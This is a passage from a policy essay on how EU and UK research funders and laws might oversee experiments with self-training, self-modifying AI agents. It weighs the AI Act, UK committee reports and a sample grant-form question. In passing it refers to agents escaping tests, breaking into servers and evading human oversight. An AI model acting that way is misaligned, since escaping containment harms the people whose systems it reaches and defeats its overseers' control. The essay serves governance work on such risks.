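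Scannell has the plainer reading of the text. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a Q&A on the Act, also lists research, development and prototyping before release as exempt. Other lawyers see more room for the Act to apply. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that it may still cover models never released to the public. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) thinks the company had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

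The Commission may soon test its view. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission won on that basis, the law would apply to internal research at the largest companies.

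Under the official's approach, the Act would probably not help much with a university project, because it would apply to an agent only once the damage had spread beyond the test. The Commission compares an escaped agent to a virus that gets out of a laboratory, but governments regulate virus laboratories before anything escapes. The self-training agent might not count as escaped, since its group deliberately gave it an internet connection.

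The United Kingdom has no comparable law. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI (the most advanced models). The ten "critical gaps" it identifies include weak controls on training and containment before release, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. The report is about AI developers in general, and its summary does not discuss research grants. Several of the gaps also exist in UKRI's terms, so a British university group whose work is not covered by UKRI's rules is not covered by an AI law either.

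### Keeping the general questions

One option is to leave the forms as they are. Research changes quickly, general questions cover dangers nobody has named yet, and new questions would lengthen forms that are already long. Funders could still improve responses by publishing examples of good answers.

The European Commission's latest advice to researchers takes a similar approach. The fourth version of its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, published in October 2026, now covers agents. The guidelines are non-binding, and the Commission describes the recommendations as "not new requirements". It says that AI does not change the principles of responsible research, and that researchers and their institutions remain accountable when they use it. On this view, a self-training group would remain accountable if its agent broke into a server.

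The principle is sound but does little to prevent the break-in. The European Commission's *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026) are mainly for people who use AI to do research, for example to write code or summarise papers. According to the Commission's announcement, the update also gives more detailed advice about using AI to evaluate funding proposals. Whether a funder may use AI to read a proposal is a separate question from how it should review a proposal to build a self-improving agent.

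The guidelines weaken the argument that the forms should be left alone because specific questions soon go out of date. The Commission first published the guidelines in 2024 and revised them in May and October 2026, but its guide to the ethics self-assessment still dates from July 2021. If the Commission can keep the guidelines up to date, it can do the same for the guide.

The EU's own advisers also argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement issued on 16 November 2026 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors, calls for more testing, oversight and protection when a deployment is very risky, acts largely on its own or would be hard to undo. It would let lower-risk uses move faster. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must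 protect human agency* (2026) lists the advisers' four recommendations: keep the rules strong, match the pace to the danger, build independent capacity to evaluate models, and build a safety system that keeps learning.

The statement's abstract does not mention grant review, and "deployments" may not include an experiment that never leaves the university, so citing it as support for a new question on the Horizon Europe form would be wrong. Still, funders could reasonably copy its approach of reserving extra scrutiny for highly autonomous systems. That approach fits poorly with a form that has the same AI question for a self-training agent and a transcription tool.

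### Adding a specific question

The second option is to keep the general questions and add one about autonomy and self-modification. It could look like this invented example.

> Will an AI agent in this project change its own code, tools, training data or weights, or train another AI system, without a person approving each change? If so, state what the agent can change, and whether this includes its monitoring or its limits; what it can reach outside its own computing environment; who can stop it at any hour, and how; and what would make you pause the experiment, and whom you would tell.

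All three test groups would have to answer "yes". The code-rewriting group could complete its answer in a paragraph. The self-training group would have to state facts that it can leave out of the current forms, and the automated biology group would have to explain its revised methods as well as its proteins.

The guidance should say that a fixed program for trying out training settings does not count as an agent. Many ordinary projects use one to test hundreds of settings overnight, and reviewers have no good reason to require a safety plan for this. The guidance should also say that calling an agent a "pipeline" does not exempt a group from answering.

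Neither funder would need new legislation. The Commission could add the question to its guide and form, and UKRI already has extra questions on animals and genetic modification that could serve as a model.

This question would add little to the paperwork that researchers already complain about with good reason. Horizon Europe receives about 30,000 eligible proposals a year. If each applicant took a minute to answer "no", that would add up to about 500 hours a year. If 1% answered "yes" and each spent a working day on the details, that would add about 2,400 hours. The average would be about six minutes per proposal. The 1% is a guess, but even at 5% the average would be under half an hour.

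A pool of a dozen specialists could read the answers to the question, which addresses the better objection that nobody is qualified to do so. If 1% of applicants answered "yes", there would be about 300 such answers a year. The programme funds around one proposal in seven and screens only those with a realistic chance of funding, so the specialists might have to read 50 or 60 a year. The funders could look for them among the experts who advise the AI Office, or at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. UKRI's peer reviewers would also do better with four concrete points to check than with a general question about ethics.

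Some groups might fund their work from other sources. This is unlikely for the self-training project, because a day of writing is little work for a grant that pays for a cluster. It is more plausible for cheap experiments. A group could leave the self-improving agent out of its proposal, truthfully answer "no", and run that part from its university's block grant. The funders could make this less likely by expecting such experiments to have university approval, whoever pays for them. They could also agree on common wording with ARIA and the national funders, so that groups would gain nothing by switching.

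Applicants could also answer "no" when they should answer "yes". Under the present form, a group that never mentions containment can say it misunderstood a vague question. A false "no" to a clear question would be much harder to excuse, which would help the funder if it later had to show that the group had broken its agreement.

The one real drawback of a specific question is that people may treat it as a complete list of concerns. Someone whose agent controls a power station but doesn't modify itself might answer "no" and think no further. This is a good reason to keep the open question next to it, but only a weak reason to drop the specific one.

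### Regulating outside funding

The third option is to write the rules into law, so that they apply to everyone who runs these experiments. No other option covers the company laboratories where the known break-ins happened. A law can also require people to report incidents, protect the person who reports them and let an official stop an experiment. A funder cannot do any of these things for work it does not pay for.

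The UK government says it will "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It is looking at how organisations could report near misses and at how to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. These measures would help a hospital that an AI agent attacks, but they wouldn't necessarily oblige a university to contain the agent. The Commons committee goes further and suggests that the country may need a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

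Laws take years, and legislators have good reasons to be careful about regulating research. A badly drafted rule could require a doctoral student to get a licence for a harmless coding agent, while a company's lawyers found a way around the rule. The AI Act shows how hard the drafting is. Legislators tried to protect science and regulate products, but lawyers and the Commission disagree about whether the Act covers an escaped agent.

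Law and funding conditions also suit different experiments. Legislators will probably keep aiming the strictest duties at the most powerful models, as the AI Act does, because those models can do the most damage and only a few companies build them. A university experiment with a small model will usually fall below any such threshold, but a funder can review its plan. The funders should therefore add the specific question now rather than wait for a law. Better grant forms would not be a reason for governments to leave the companies unregulated.

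Neither measure would do much to stop someone from downloading an open model and letting it rewrite itself at home. The Commons committee notes that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are difficult to control once released. The best chance to limit that risk is when a developer decides whether to publish the weights. A funded group makes the same decision at the end of its project, and both funders currently encourage it to share as much as it can.
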